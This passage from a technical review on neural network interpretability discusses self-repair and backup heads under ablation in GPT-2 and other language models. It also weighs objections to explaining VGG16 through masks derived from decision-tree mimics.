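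Later studies disagree about whether backups are dormant until something fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) reused Li and Janson's GPT-2-small task, completing a sentence with the right name. Removing the three heads that mainly supply the name lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Removing those three and eight known backup heads at the same time did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

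The method deletes each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect of deleting them grows. It ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Removing three other heads, which caused similar damage, did not expose the backups.

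Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent compensation usually comes from an opposing effect that was already active before the ablation. Suppose a neuron directly adds 3 to a logit and also drives a later neuron that subtracts 1. Deleting the first neuron removes both effects, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The difference of 1 counts as self-repair, although no neuron became active in response to the deletion.

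Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. They varied the signal in one or two important neurons from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer and measured the contributions of later components. The contribution of a backup that responds only to a failure should stay flat and then rise, while that of a counterweight should change in a straight line. Of the 81 components, 68 changed reliably in a straight line, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers had selected components connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

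In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both processes in GPT-2 XL. After they removed ten heads, other components restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression by heads that normally oppose the answer accounted for 0.32 of this, and larger net contributions from the remaining components accounted for 0.51. The 0.51 may include the effects of other components that oppose the answer. Compensation also shrank with model size. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the smallest model in another family, with 410 million parameters, more than made up the loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38.

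Compensation mainly weakens negative results from masking. If deleting a neuron doesn't change the prediction, the network may still use that neuron, because the rest of the network can compensate for its loss. A deletion that does change the prediction does so despite any compensation.

The masked VGG16 also has fewer ways to compensate than a language model, because its later layers receive no information about the image except the masked activations. But the remaining neurons in the masked layer can still carry duplicate evidence, and later neurons can offset the mask's effect. Gong and colleagues' method could help find the duplicates. One would apply a "none to class k" mask and then look for neurons whose deletion matters more than it did before.

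### Interpreting the tree instead of the network

The third objection applies to masks that come from a mimic. Hada and colleagues accept the criticism that interpreting a mimic explains the mimic and not the original model. A tree may rely on a neuron that the network hardly uses. They reply that they tested the tree's masks in the network itself, where most worked.

The reply establishes that these neurons can control VGG16. A mimic could also fail the test, as the sparse linear classifier did. But the masks do not confirm the rest of the tree. For example, the version with one leaf per class separates aircraft and road vehicles from all the other classes before it separates airliners from warplanes, while VGG16 computes the scores for all 16 classes together. A mask that turns airliners into warplanes would work equally well whether or not the network made decisions in anything like that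 order.

Hada and colleagues also concede that the same network might yield very different trees, and therefore different masks. They answer that each mask would still have its stated effect, because they check it in the network. This supports using masks to control the network, but weakens the case that a mask explains the network's decisions. If two masks with no neurons in common both made the network classify airliners as warplanes, we could not say that either had identified the only neurons responsible for that decision. Five random starts gave similar results, but they did not deliberately look for a different mask. One way to do so would be to train a second tree without the neurons that the first mask changed, and then test its mask in VGG16.
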